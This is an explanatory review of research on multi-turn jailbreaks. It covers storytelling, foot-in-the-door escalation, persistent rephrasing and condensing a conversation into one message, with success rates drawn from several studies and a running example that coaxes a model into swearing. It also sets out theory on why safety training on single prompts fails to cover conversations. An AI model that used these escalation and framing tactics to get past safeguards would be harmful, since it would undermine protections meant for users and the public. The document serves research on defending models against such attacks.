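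Storytelling broke Qwen2.5 7B on 63% of the turns that used it, Gemma 2 9B on 47% and Llama 3.1 8B on 38%. Logical argument worked better than storytelling on Llama (53%) but worse on Qwen (47%). The paper doesn't single out a storytelling rate for the fourth model, Mistral 7B, but it lists storytelling and logical argument as the main successful tactics on all four models.

The 47% is the break rate for storytelling attacks on Gemma, not the share of Gemma's failures that storytelling caused. Suppose an attacker uses storytelling 100 times and succeeds 47 times, then uses logical argument 1,000 times and succeeds 200 times. Storytelling has the higher break rate, but it accounts for only 19% of the successes.

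Feng and colleagues say that Gemma fails almost entirely through storytelling, but their entropy figures imply that other tactics must have played a larger part than this suggests. Entropy measures how widely a model's failures were spread across tactics, and it is zero when a single tactic accounts for all of them. Gemma's entropy was 1.08 bits, which was the lowest of the four models but still higher than the 1 bit that two equally common tactics would give.

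These results provide little evidence about gradual stories. The attacking model's training rewarded early success, and on all four target models the median successful attack worked with its first message. Most of the successful storytelling attacks therefore probably set up the fiction in a single message. The same training may explain why tactics that start with a small request and work up to a larger one rarely succeeded, since it did little to encourage the attacking model to use them.

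The attacking model also chose when to tell a story. It may have saved stories for requests where they worked well, and it used its later tactics on the harder requests, where the opening had failed. The researchers therefore describe the break rates as observational and suggest assigning tactics at random at matched points in a conversation. The human testers in Scale AI's study also chose their own tactics, and fiction was the main one in fewer than one in eight of their successes.

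### Why might a story add something?

The attack may work because the model tries to keep the story consistent with earlier turns. Infosecurity Magazine's *GPT-5 Safeguards Bypassed Using Storytelling-Driven Jailbreak* reports this explanation from the security company NeuralTrust, but describes no comparison with conversations without a story.

If consistency matters, the plot should matter too. A model should be more likely to keep a rule against swearing when it plays a boatswain who has promised his daughter never to swear than when it plays a short-tempered one, even if the story's length and the final request are the same. The published tests do not vary the plot in this way. STAR's shuffling result fits the idea, but shuffling would also disrupt an ordinary technical conversation. *Persistent Personas?* is some evidence against the idea, because its models stayed in character less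 over time.

A single-turn prompt has to put the fictional frame next to the request, and a model trained to resist such prompts may recognize the combination. In a long story, the frame is already in the history, so the latest message doesn't have to restate it and can be short and ordinary. This explanation seems plausible but is still conjecture.

STAR cannot test whether a role keeps its influence without being repeated, because every message in that attack repeats the role. Luz de Araujo and colleagues set the character only once, at the start, and its influence declined. But each new turn of the harbour story adds to the fiction, which may keep the frame strong without anyone restating it. A direct test would run the same story twice, once with a reminder in every message that it is fiction and once without any reminders.

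One possible cause is that the model is unsure whether a story makes the content acceptable, since novels contain swearing, cruelty and crime. Chowdhury and colleagues provide some relevant evidence from single messages. They compared the model's internal activity on harmful requests with its activity on harmless requests about the same topic. When role-play succeeded, the difference stayed strong as the model read the request but shrank as it began to answer. Reversing some of the changes that role-play had caused made the model refuse again.

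So the model had not simply missed the harm. It could have detected the harm but treated it as acceptable in fiction, which this measurement would not show. Comparing different kinds of content could test this. Working instructions for a weapon are as dangerous inside a story as outside it, while a boatswain's swearing may be acceptable in a novel. If doubt about what is acceptable in fiction is the cause, adding a story should change the model's response to the swearing more than its response to the instructions.

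### Training on role-play and testing on stories

No published study appears to have trained a model on single-turn role-play and then tested it on long stories. The closest substitutes answer only part of this central question.

Li, Wen and colleagues provide the training half. For a harmful request *q* and a persona *p*, they want the persona to make no difference to safety:

$$P(\text{safe reply} \mid p, q) \approx P(\text{safe reply} \mid q)$$

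One defense trains the model to reply under a persona much as it would without one, and combines this with preference learning and harmless examples. On personas from outside the training set, the average attack success rate fell from 60.1% to 5.4% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 30.2% to 5.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen's refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.4% to 9.1%, and its ability to play a character barely changed. The main tests all use single messages.

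This method may be hard to extend to stories, because it relies on the model already refusing the same request without the persona. If the trainers removed the story from the harbour conversation, the sixth message would be only a complaint about polite dialogue, which the model has no reason to refuse.

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a model trained with personas in multi-turn conversations. The model failed in 1 of 50 conversations (2%) and a comparison model failed in 3 (6%). The paper says this sample is too small for statistical claims, and the test used general multi-turn attacks rather than long stories. The models that Rahman and colleagues trained on the X-Teaming data had multi-turn attacks in their training, so their results cannot show how far single-turn role-play training carries over to multi-turn attacks.

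## Does the gradual build-up matter, or only the number of attempts?

The harbour story differs from a single message in its set-up, its length and the number of attempts the user gets, and any of these could explain why the model complies.

If the gradual build-up matters, developers have to include conversations that escalate gradually in safety training. If only the number of attempts matters, making single-message failures rarer would also shrink the multi-turn gap, because each extra attempt would be less likely to work.

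Several studies hold one or two of these factors fixed while changing another. They cover gradual build-up in general, and none uses a story that develops over many turns.

### Leaving out a turn

In a small experiment, Russinovich and colleagues tested how the order and content of turns affected whether Llama 2 70B would break the no-swearing rule. The first user turn asked for a short history of English profanity, the second for a history of one swear word, and the third for a paragraph using that word, which the request called "it". The researchers then left out or reworded turns and measured how likely the model was to open its reply with "Sure", which usually means it will comply.

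| Turns the model received | Probability of complying with the last one |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First and second | 99.99% |
| Second and third | 17.3% |
| All three | 99.9% |
| All three, but the third names the word outright | under 1% |

The last two rows have the same number of turns and almost the same length, but changing a few words cuts compliance from 99.9% to under 1%, so neither length nor repetition can explain the difference. Build-up evidently has limits too, since a complete set-up did not help once the user named the word.

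The 17.3% is harder to interpret because removing the first turn both takes away relevant set-up and shortens the conversation. The researchers did not try replacing that turn with an unrelated question of the same length.

In a follow-up, the researchers gave the model its own answer to the second turn one sentence at a time. Compliance with the third turn generally became more likely with each added sentence, except one that acknowledged the word was controversial, so the effect depended on more than length. The probability still climbed to 100% after they removed the most influential sentence, which shows that no single sentence was essential.

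All of these results come from one example on a 2023 model. The percentages give the probability that a reply opens with a particular word, so 99.9% does not mean that the attack worked in 999 of 1,000 conversations. A reply that starts with "Sure" could still continue with a clean paragraph.

### Escalation against persistence

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), reviewed 45 multi-turn attack methods and ran larger tests on a few. In one test, they sent 100 harmful requests to four models in three ways. The direct attack made each request once. The persistent attack slightly reworded a refused request and tried again, up to ten times. The escalating attack used FITD, short for "foot in the door", which starts with safe, related topics and works up to the request within ten turns.

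| Model | Direct request | Persistent rephrasing | Escalation | Ten independent tries (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

The last column applies the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ to the direct success rate *p* to give the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. It does not come from the paper. On three of the four models, it is within four points of the escalation result, so anyone who saw only the direct and escalation columns could conclude that escalation is no better than trying ten times.

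*AutoAdv* (2025) reports only two success rates, 35% in one turn and 86% in five, and attributes the rise to gradual steering and worn-down defences. But five independent tries at 35% each would succeed at least once about 88% of the time, so we can't tell from these rates whether the rise came from steering or repetition.

The persistence column in *SoK* can help separate the effect of gradual build-up from that of the number of attempts. On GPT-4o, if each try had an independent 12% chance of success, five tries would succeed about 47% of the time, and the ten that the test allowed would succeed about 72% of the time. Persistent rephrasing succeeded on only 18% of requests. Since escalation succeeded on 71 of the 100 requests, at least 53 must have succeeded with escalation but not with persistence.

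### Why did the retries add so little?

Success and failure clearly clustered by request. The simplest reason would be that some requests are much harder than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore gives each request its own success probability, θᵢ. *The Great Pretender* (2026) does the same and assumes that tries are independent only once that probability is fixed. For *K* requests with an average success probability of θ̄, the expected success rate after *N* tries is then

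$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[1-(1-\theta_i)^N\right] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar{\theta})^N$$

When some requests are harder than others, repeated independent tries succeed less often than they would if every request had the average chance of success. Suppose 11 of 100 requests always work and each of the other 89 works 0.8% of the time. One try per request then succeeds about 12% of the time on average, and ten independent tries succeed about 18% of the time. These match the rates measured on GPT-4o, so the low persistence result doesn't prove that one refusal causes the next.

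The gradual build-up may still matter. The persistent attack continued in the same conversation, where the model could see that it had already refused. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested how a refusal affects the next reply. Nine commercial models received an exaggerated request for a negative opinion about some type of institution, which they usually refused, and then a milder version. Four models were more willing to comply with the milder request after the exaggerated one than when the milder request came first, three were less willing, and two showed no clear change. Compliance rose from 29.3% to 65.8% on Claude Opus 5 and fell from 24.7% to 1.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

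These requests were mild, and the second was smaller than the first, whereas the persistent attack repeated the same request. When Jordan tried the technique on requests that the models had refused in public safety tests, no model became significantly more willing. The effect of an earlier refusal seems to depend on the model and the request, so a fair test of repetition should also include retries in fresh conversations.

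The persistent attack's rewordings were also slight. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a success rate over many tries means little unless the tries really differ. In one of its own experiments, every try used the same prompt and the target model's randomness was switched off, so a hundred tries were nearly identical. Ten light rewordings of a request are better than identical ones, but they are a weak substitute for ten different approaches.

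Escalation might have a smaller lead over a more inventive single-message attack. Crescendo led PAIR by only 16 points on GPT-4, whereas escalation led persistence by 53 points here. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) makes the comparison fairer by limiting multi-turn attacks to five turns and letting PAIR query the target up to five times.

Two other features of the *SoK* test may have favored escalation. A refusal is usually much shorter than an answer, so the escalating conversations probably contained more text, even with a similar number of turns. The test also relied on a single judge, GPT-4o, and in *MT-JailBench* FITD's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when three judges had to agree. Using the same judge for all three attacks helps, but if that judge accepts partial answers, it may still favor the attack that draws out the most text.

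### Does the order of the turns matter?

A second experiment in *SoK* varied the content of the turns but kept their number the same. Before the final request, the model received a series of questions, each labelled with a level of malice. The questions rose steadily in malice, stayed mild throughout, or mixed the levels without rising steadily. The experiment used 50 final requests and seven older open models.

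| Model | Rising | Mild throughout | Mixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues conclude that organizing the turns has an effect beyond that of accumulated context. Their table supports this much better for some models than for others. Mild questions did as well as escalating ones on both Vicuna models and came within ten points on Mistral, ChatGLM and Qwen2. They fell well behind only on Llama 3 and Gemma 2. The paper lists ChatGLM among the models with the most pronounced gap, but that gap is eight points, or four requests out of 50.

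The mixed-order results don't fit a single explanation. On the Vicuna models, mixing the severity levels made the attack far less successful, perhaps because a severe question early in the conversation made the model more likely to refuse later ones. On Mistral, mixing made no difference. On Gemma 2, mixed questions did nearly as well as rising ones, so including some severe questions may have mattered more than their order. Llama 3 is the only model where a steady rise beat both alternatives by a wide margin.

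Even that result is less certain than it looks. Elsewhere in the paper, apparently the same steadily rising schedule succeeded 68% of the time on Llama 3 instead of 82%, and 96% on ChatGLM instead of 74%. If results can vary that much between runs, the smaller differences in the table are very weak evidence.

Another test in the paper suggests that adapting the turns as the conversation develops helps. With the same limits on turns and retries, an attack that followed one fixed plan succeeded on 54% of requests to GPT-4o, while an attack in which a language model read the conversation and chose what to do next succeeded on 82%. The adaptive attack also had several plans to choose from, so some of its advantage could come from a wider search.

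### Does length alone weaken refusals?

A long conversation might weaken refusals simply because it contains a lot of text. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) tested this by padding harmful tasks for AI agents (models that use software tools) with up to 200,000 tokens of random text. GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to nearly 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%, but the paper gives the final rate as about 10% in one place and half the original rate in another. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high.

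Length therefore has no consistent effect on refusals. Fewer refusals also did not mean more successful attacks, because Grok 4 Fast's performance on harmless tasks also fell to zero at 200,000 tokens. The effects mostly appeared beyond 5,000 or 10,000 tokens, but the successful conversations in Scale AI's MHJ dataset average about 2,700 tokens, so length alone is unlikely to explain their success.

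A short harmless exchange before a request doesn't seem to make models more likely to comply, and it can evidently make them less likely to, at least with requests for an opinion. Jordan also had the models answer a harmless factual question before the request for an opinion. Compliance was 3.7 to 34.5 points lower on all nine models than with no earlier question.

In most attack studies, length and number of turns increase together. *SEMA* (2026) trained a small model to write multi-turn attacks with limits of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 turns. The attacks improved up to seven turns and then got worse, possibly because the small model could not write good ten-turn conversations. The total amount of text followed the same pattern, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more turns from the effect of more text.

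### Putting the whole conversation into one message

Some of the strongest evidence that separate turns are not important comes from Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*. They combined the user's messages from each successful MHJ conversation into a single prompt, a method they call M2S ("multi-turn to single-turn"). They tried three layouts for the combined prompt and compared each with replaying the original conversation turn by turn.

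| Model | Original conversation | Single message, range across the three layouts | Best of the three layouts for each conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 17.5 points compares the best of three single messages with one conversation, which gives the single-message side three tries. The middle column is a fairer comparison. There, all three single-message layouts beat the conversation on Mistral, and two did on GPT-4o, one of them by 14.3 points, but all three lost to it on Llama 3 70B.

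The extra tries also change the result for the safety filter Llama Guard 3. It missed 66.1% of the original conversations and 56.6% to 58.5% of the single messages, depending on the layout. Only the best-of-three figure, 71.0%, supports the paper's claim that single messages get past the filter more easily.

Ha and colleagues also used a stricter measure, how often a reply received the maximum harmfulness score. By this measure, the conversation was more effective than the single message in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and layout. On GPT-4o mini, the rate was 31.7% for the conversation and between 15.6% and 22.9% for the single message, depending on the layout.

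The comparison has flaws in both directions. The conversations were handicapped, as is usual in a replay test. The researchers also scored only the last reply of each conversation, whereas a combined prompt asks for all the answers in one reply. On the other hand, every conversation in the dataset had already succeeded once, so the condensed prompts used material that a skilled person had already found to work.

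Despite those flaws, M2S shows that an attack can often work without the model's intermediate replies. This is some evidence against the idea that a model gives way mainly because it follows its own earlier text. The combined prompts were also about 60% shorter than the conversations, which is further evidence that length alone doesn't explain why the attacks work.

### Replaying only the last few turns

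Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, kept the turns separate but removed the earliest ones. They took successful attacks of up to five turns, replayed only the last few user messages in a new conversation, and let the target model write new replies. If *v* is the original attack's score and *v*ₖ is the score after replaying the last *k* messages, the number of turns still needed is

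$$H = \min\{\,k : v_k \ge v - \epsilon\,\}$$

where ε is a small allowance for a lower score. On average, about half of the messages were enough. For 111 successful five-turn attacks on Llama 3.3 70B, the average was 51%. Among two-turn attacks, the final message alone was enough in roughly 54% to 64% of cases, depending on the attack method.

These figures probably understate how much history an attack needs. The method tries each possible length and keeps the shortest one that works, so one lucky reply can make a short history look sufficient. It also leaves the number undefined when no replay recovers the original score. The researchers suggest repeating each replay for more reliable estimates.

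They also gave failed attacks five more turns, starting from the point where each had come closest to success. The success rate of one attack method rose by an average of 10.5 points across six models when the attack kept the full history up to that point, and by 17.4 points when it kept only the part that a replay had shown to be necessary. Some earlier turns had apparently made the attack less likely to succeed, which would be surprising if every additional turn weakened the model's resistance. But finding the shorter history takes extra replays, so this comparison doesn't hold the number of queries fixed.

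Wei and colleagues add that the removed turns may have been needed to find the later ones. An attacker might use the first three turns of a harbour story to learn what kind of quarrel the model will write, and afterwards need only the last three to get the swearing. Half of a five-turn attack is still more than one message, so the result is consistent with build-up mattering in many cases.

### Why the studies disagree

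The studies define a single-turn attack differently. In *SoK*, it is the bare request, while in M2S it contains every step of a conversation that worked. A harbour story condensed into one turn would keep most of the build-up, because it would still introduce the boatswain, drop the crate and start the quarrel before asking for rougher dialogue. Escalation can therefore beat a direct request by a wide margin even when a condensed conversation does about as well as the original.

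*SoK* and M2S also count tries differently. The persistent attack in *SoK* had to overcome refusals with small changes of wording, while M2S kept the best of three quite different layouts. Starting a new conversation with a substantially different message for each try might bring the success rate much closer to that of a gradual attack. If so, much of the published multi-turn advantage would come from having more chances. *SoK* did not test that kind of retry.

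In the comparison that favored longer conversations, Song and colleagues grouped the requests by how many turns a successful attack needed. The six-turn group may therefore contain harder requests, and this grouping could also explain part of the trend.

A method can find new failures without having a higher success rate. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025), adaptive multi-turn attacks beat adaptive single-turn ones for some tasks and models but not others, but they always added coverage because some failures appeared only in later turns. A developer who wants to know how a model can fail would need both kinds of test, even if their average success rates were equal.

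Repetition probably explains much of the gap in studies that compare one message with several turns. It cannot explain why naming the swear word made the set-up fail on Llama 2, and in *SoK*, slight rewording was far less effective than escalation on all four models. The content of the earlier turns seems to matter on at least some models. There is weaker evidence that those turns must come in a particular order.

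The question is still open for hardened models. None of the models in the M2S experiment had extra training against single-message role-play, which is what the harbour story becomes when it is condensed. A hardened model might refuse the condensed version but still write the swearing on the sixth turn of the conversation.

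## Why does training on single prompts leave conversations uncovered?

A developer can choose the prompts in a safety training set, but nobody can list in advance the conversation histories a model will encounter. Those depend on what users write and how the model replies, and the replies change whenever the developer retrains the model. This may be why refusals learned on single prompts give way in longer conversations. The theory shows only that training on single prompts carries no guarantee for conversations, not that it must fail there.

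### How a history forms

The first history is just the user's opening message. At turn *t*, the model bases its reply *a*ₜ on the history so far, which *TRACE* calls *h*ₜ. The user reads that reply and writes the next message, *u*ₜ₊₁, and both become part of the next history:

$$h_{t+1} = (h_t,\; a_t,\; u_{t+1})$$

On the second turn of the harbour story, the model could invent a short-tempered boatswain, a calm one or none at all, and the user would write a different third message in each case. If there were only ten plausible messages and ten plausible replies at every turn, the sixth reply could follow any of 100 billion histories, far more than the 262,000 examples in WildJailbreak.

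The count overstates the problem, because models can handle inputs they have never seen. A new single request usually differs in wording from every training prompt, but a hardened model may still refuse it. Histories are a problem only if they differ from the training prompts in ways that affect refusal. The harbour history might, because it is longer, the model wrote much of it, and the request for swearing never appears in one place.

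Adding recorded conversations to the training set helps only in part. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual shortcut in general dialogue training, which treats a recorded conversation as one long prompt and trains the model only on the last reply. The earlier replies came from an older version of the model. Suppose a developer records harbour stories and trains the model to keep the sixth reply free of harmful content. The retrained model may also write a calmer crew in its second reply, and users will then respond with messages that no recording contains. Statisticians call this difference between training inputs and real ones covariate shift.

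Gao and colleagues instead had the current model generate new conversations in each round of training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way outperformed a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in long conversations. Its lead over models trained on recorded histories was clearest in the later turns. These were ordinary conversations with a simulated user, so the result concerns reply quality, not safety.

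### Compounding errors

Ross and Bagnell described this problem much earlier in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). In imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions, but its own actions determine what it faces next. One of their test tasks was a racing game. An expert driver mostly stays on the track, so the recordings contain few examples of getting back onto it. A program that drifts onto the grass is in a situation it never learned to handle, and it will probably make another mistake.

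They showed that the resulting losses can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem as

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Here *J*(π) is the program's expected total cost over *T* steps, *J*(π\*) is the expert's, and ε is the chance that the program picks the wrong action in a situation the expert encountered. The cost of each step is at most 1. *T* is squared because the program has *T* chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can raise the cost of up to *T* steps.

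The table shows the expected number of mistakes when ε is 1%. The second column assumes that the program recovers immediately from each mistake, and the third assumes that the first mistake makes every later step go wrong.

| Steps | Immediate recovery | No recovery | Theorem's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 16 |

If the program doesn't recover from its mistakes, doubling the length nearly quadruples their number. In DAgger, Ross and colleagues' remedy, the program acts, the expert says what to do in the situations the program reached, and those answers are added to the training data. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to length, provided the expert could recover quickly from the program's errors.

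A better method of learning from recordings would not always avoid the problem. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) constructs tasks in which errors must compound, because the learner has no information about what the expert would do in situations missing from the recordings.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a more hopeful result for learners that maximize the probability of the expert's recorded actions, which is also how language models usually learn from examples. For a fully predictable expert and *n* complete demonstrations, it proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

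$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^*}\big) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side measures how much the learner's complete sequences of actions and situations differ from the expert's, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The length of the task does not appear on the right, so errors need not grow quadratically with length. But the guarantee requires complete demonstrations, which for a chatbot would be whole conversations, and a set of single prompts doesn't include any.

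Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a similar bound for dialogue. If ε*ᵢ* is how far the trained model's behaviour at turn *i* departs from that of the model in the recordings, the difference in total reward over *H* turns is at most

$$R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\epsilon_i$$

where *R*ₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward for one turn. In a six-turn conversation, a departure on the first turn counts six times and one on the last turn counts once. Their example is a maths tutor that makes a small logical slip. The student objects or gets confused, and a tutor trained only on flawless lessons has not learned to recover.

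Wang and colleagues' theorem shows that the mismatch compounds at most quadratically, so it could be much smaller in actual conversations, though they conclude that it does compound quadratically. A second bound of the same form covers differences between simulated and real users. Training against a simulated attacker therefore also leaves a gap, since real attackers may behave differently.

### Do errors compound in language models?

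The closest measurements come from tasks unrelated to safety. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) compares the histories of a trained AI agent with those of the expert model it had learned to imitate. The distance between them dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and rose steadily after that. Most jailbreak conversations in the studies above have ten turns or fewer, so they end before the distance began to rise. But an agent's turns are not equivalent to chat turns, so the threshold may not apply to chat.

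*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model makes more errors on a long, simple task when its history contains its own earlier errors. Showing the model only the most recent turns reduced the effect, but telling it to check its work did not remove it. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect occurs regardless of model size but disappears when the model reasons before answering. This compounding of errors may therefore matter less for current reasoning models. The task was a dictionary lookup with a running sum, which involved nothing like a user pressing for forbidden content.

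The comparison with imitation learning also fails in an important way, because the racing program reaches the grass through its own error, whereas the model makes no mistake in the first five turns of the harbour story. A careful human writer would also have described the boatswain and the quarrel. The history at the sixth turn is unfamiliar because the training set has no stories like it. Compounding would be a better description if the model let one mild oath through on the fourth turn and then wrote stronger ones to match.

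The theorem also uses an average error rate over the situations in the recordings. A person attempting a jailbreak looks for the histories where the model does worst, and the model can fail often on those even when its average error rate is low.

### Mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. One, which they called mismatched generalization, arises because a model learns language from far more varied text than its safety training contains, so it acquires abilities that safety training never covers. Their clearest example uses Base64, a code that turns text into letters, digits and symbols. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models at the time, could read requests in Base64 and answered some that they refused in plain English.

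The other weakness is competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions, continue text naturally and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Wei and colleagues put the DAN prompt in this category.

Long stories fit the first account well. Models learn to sustain a plot from novels and scripts, while publicly available safety data contain few conversations of any kind. Ren and colleagues similarly argue that harmless-looking questions connected to harmful topics appear in the text models learn from but not in their safety data. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes the problem to overfitting, in which a model learns the patterns in a limited safety set and misses new ones. Competing objectives may also contribute, because instruction training rewards a model for acting on feedback, and the sixth harbour message is ordinary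 feedback on a draft.

But *Jailbroken* considers a single altered prompt and does not let the attacker change the message history. A Base64 request is unusual from the start and stays the same however the model replies. Every message in the harbour story is in plain English and unremarkable on its own. Mismatched generalization can explain that failure only if the history as a whole can be unfamiliar even when each message is familiar.

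The account also provides no way to measure how unfamiliar a prompt is. Safety training carries over to many prompts it never included, and unless researchers can predict which ones, they can call almost any successful jailbreak a mismatch afterwards. In the account's favor, researchers used the two ideas to design new attacks that succeeded on over 96% of the test prompts. This is better evidence than explaining old attacks after the fact, although it concerns single messages and models from 2023.

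### Shallow safety alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found a weakness in the first few words of each reply. Llama 2 7B Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base version of the model, which had no safety training, continue from the opening words of a refusal, its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words.

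When Qi and colleagues supplied the start of a harmful answer, safety-trained models produced harmful content more often as the supplied text grew longer, going from almost never to more than half the time. They call this shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

Their explanation resembles the argument about histories, on a smaller scale. People who write training examples do not write answers that start to comply with a harmful request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it receives hardly any penalty there. In both cases, the model's good behaviour during training keeps it out of the situations where it still needs to learn.

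*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this account to conversations and calls it the root of multi-turn failures. It argues that an attacker steers the conversation until the natural opening for the next reply is a compliant one. On the sixth turn of the harbour story, the natural opening is a line of dialogue, and once the model has started writing the boatswain's shouts, little in its training would make it stop.

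This explains why the opening of the last reply matters so much, but not how the earlier turns change that opening. A model could learn to break off mid-sentence and still fail to detect that a complaint about polite dockhands is a request for swearing. DERTA, one of the four defences in Scale AI's study, trains a model to break off partway, but it failed more often than the other three against human testers. It was also weak against single messages.

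Before any extra training, Ma and colleagues instructed models to begin each reply by assessing the user's intent and deciding whether to comply or refuse. When the researchers forced the decision to be a refusal, every reply was safe. When the models made the decision themselves, the average share of safe replies across five multi-turn tests rose from 46.1% to 71.8% for Qwen3 8B, but only from 59.9% to 66.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. When the instruction also allowed a safe redirection, Llama reached just 60.5%. The opening decision seems to control the rest of the reply, but the models still often made the wrong decision.

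### Equal training loss, unequal risk

*TRACE* turns the argument about changing histories into a formal result. It measures risk as the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation of *T* turns:

$$\mathcal{R}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(a_t \text{ is unsafe given } h_t)$$

Its first claim is that two models can have the same training loss while their risks differ by *T*, the largest difference possible. The loss, which scores how well a model has learned its examples, depends only on how the model responds to the training prompts, so two models that respond to those prompts identically have the same loss. If an attacker opens with a message longer than any training prompt, every later history includes that message and can't match a training prompt. The loss therefore doesn't depend on how the models respond to the attacker. Over ten turns, one model could give no unsafe replies while the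 other gives ten.

With *T* = 1, the same proof shows that a low loss guarantees nothing about a new single prompt. Adding conversations to the training set does not avoid the problem, because any training set is finite, and *TRACE* acknowledges that the result applies to its own method. The proof therefore cannot explain why models do worse in conversations than on single messages. Real models do not behave arbitrarily on new inputs. They generalize well to some and badly to others, and the proof does not show which group long conversations belong to.

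The second claim is about accumulation. If a model has at least a 5% chance of failing on each turn, given that it has not failed already, the chance of at least one failure in ten turns is at least

$$1-(1-0.05)^{10} \approx 40\%$$

The turns do not have to be independent, but each one has to carry the risk. The harbour story does not fit this well, because a request to describe the dawn has almost no chance of producing a swear word. If the first five turns were safe and the sixth had a 5% chance of failure, the risk for the whole conversation would be 5%. If every turn carries a risk, the calculation is the same as for repeated attempts and involves no build-up.

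The third claim describes shallow alignment mathematically. A model can satisfy preference training by lowering only the probability of the rejected reply's first word. If that probability falls from 50% to 0.5%, the whole reply becomes a hundred times less likely, but the rest of it is just as likely as before once that word has appeared.

### When would single-turn training carry over?

*TRACE* also proves that training on single requests can limit the risk in conversations under certain conditions. The theorem considers every point in the model's replies where the original model might have written an unsafe next token. Adding up the probabilities that the original model gives to those tokens produces a total called the risk budget, *B*. Four other quantities then determine the limit:

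- Coverage, ρ, is the share of the budget at points that have a match in the training data. A match is a point in a rejected training reply whose request has the same harmful intent, and where training did make unsafe tokens less likely.
- Suppression, Δ, is the size of that reduction on a logarithmic scale. A suppression of 2 means that training divided the unsafe probability by at least *e*², or about 7.4.
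- Transfer slack, ε, allows for differences between a point in the conversation and its match. A slack of 0.3 lets their unsafe probabilities differ by a factor of 1.35, and a slack of 1.2 by a factor of 3.3.
- Leakage, *L*, is any increase in unsafe probability at points outside the covered share.

The bound is

$$\mathcal{R}_T \le \big[\,1-\rho\,(1-e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta})\,\big]\,B + L$$

The exponent 2ε−Δ combines three comparisons at each covered point, two of which add the slack ε. The new model's unsafe probability in the conversation is at most *e*^ε times its probability at the match. Training divided the probability at the match by at least *e*^Δ. The original model's probability at the match was at most *e*^ε times its probability at the same point in the conversation. Together, these make the new model's unsafe probability in the conversation at most *e*^(2ε−Δ) times the original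 model's.

With coverage of 0.6, suppression of 2 and no leakage, the factor in square brackets depends only on the slack.

| Transfer slack | Largest difference allowed | Factor applied to the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 0.55 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 times | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 3.3 times | 1.30 |

At a slack of 0.3, the theorem limits the risk to about 55% of the budget. At 1.2, the limit is 130% of the budget, so the theorem guarantees no reduction. The limit equals the budget when the slack is half the suppression. In this example, even unlimited suppression could not bring the limit below 40% of the budget, because that share has no match in the training data.

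A factor of 1.30 does not mean that the risk rose by 30%, because the theorem uses the same slack for both comparisons even if only one needs it. Suppose the new model is 3.3 times as likely to write something unsafe in the conversation as at the match, while the original model is equally likely to do so in both places. The same steps then give an exponent of 1.2 − 2 instead of 2.4 − 2, and the factor falls to about 0.67.

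### Could anyone measure these quantities?

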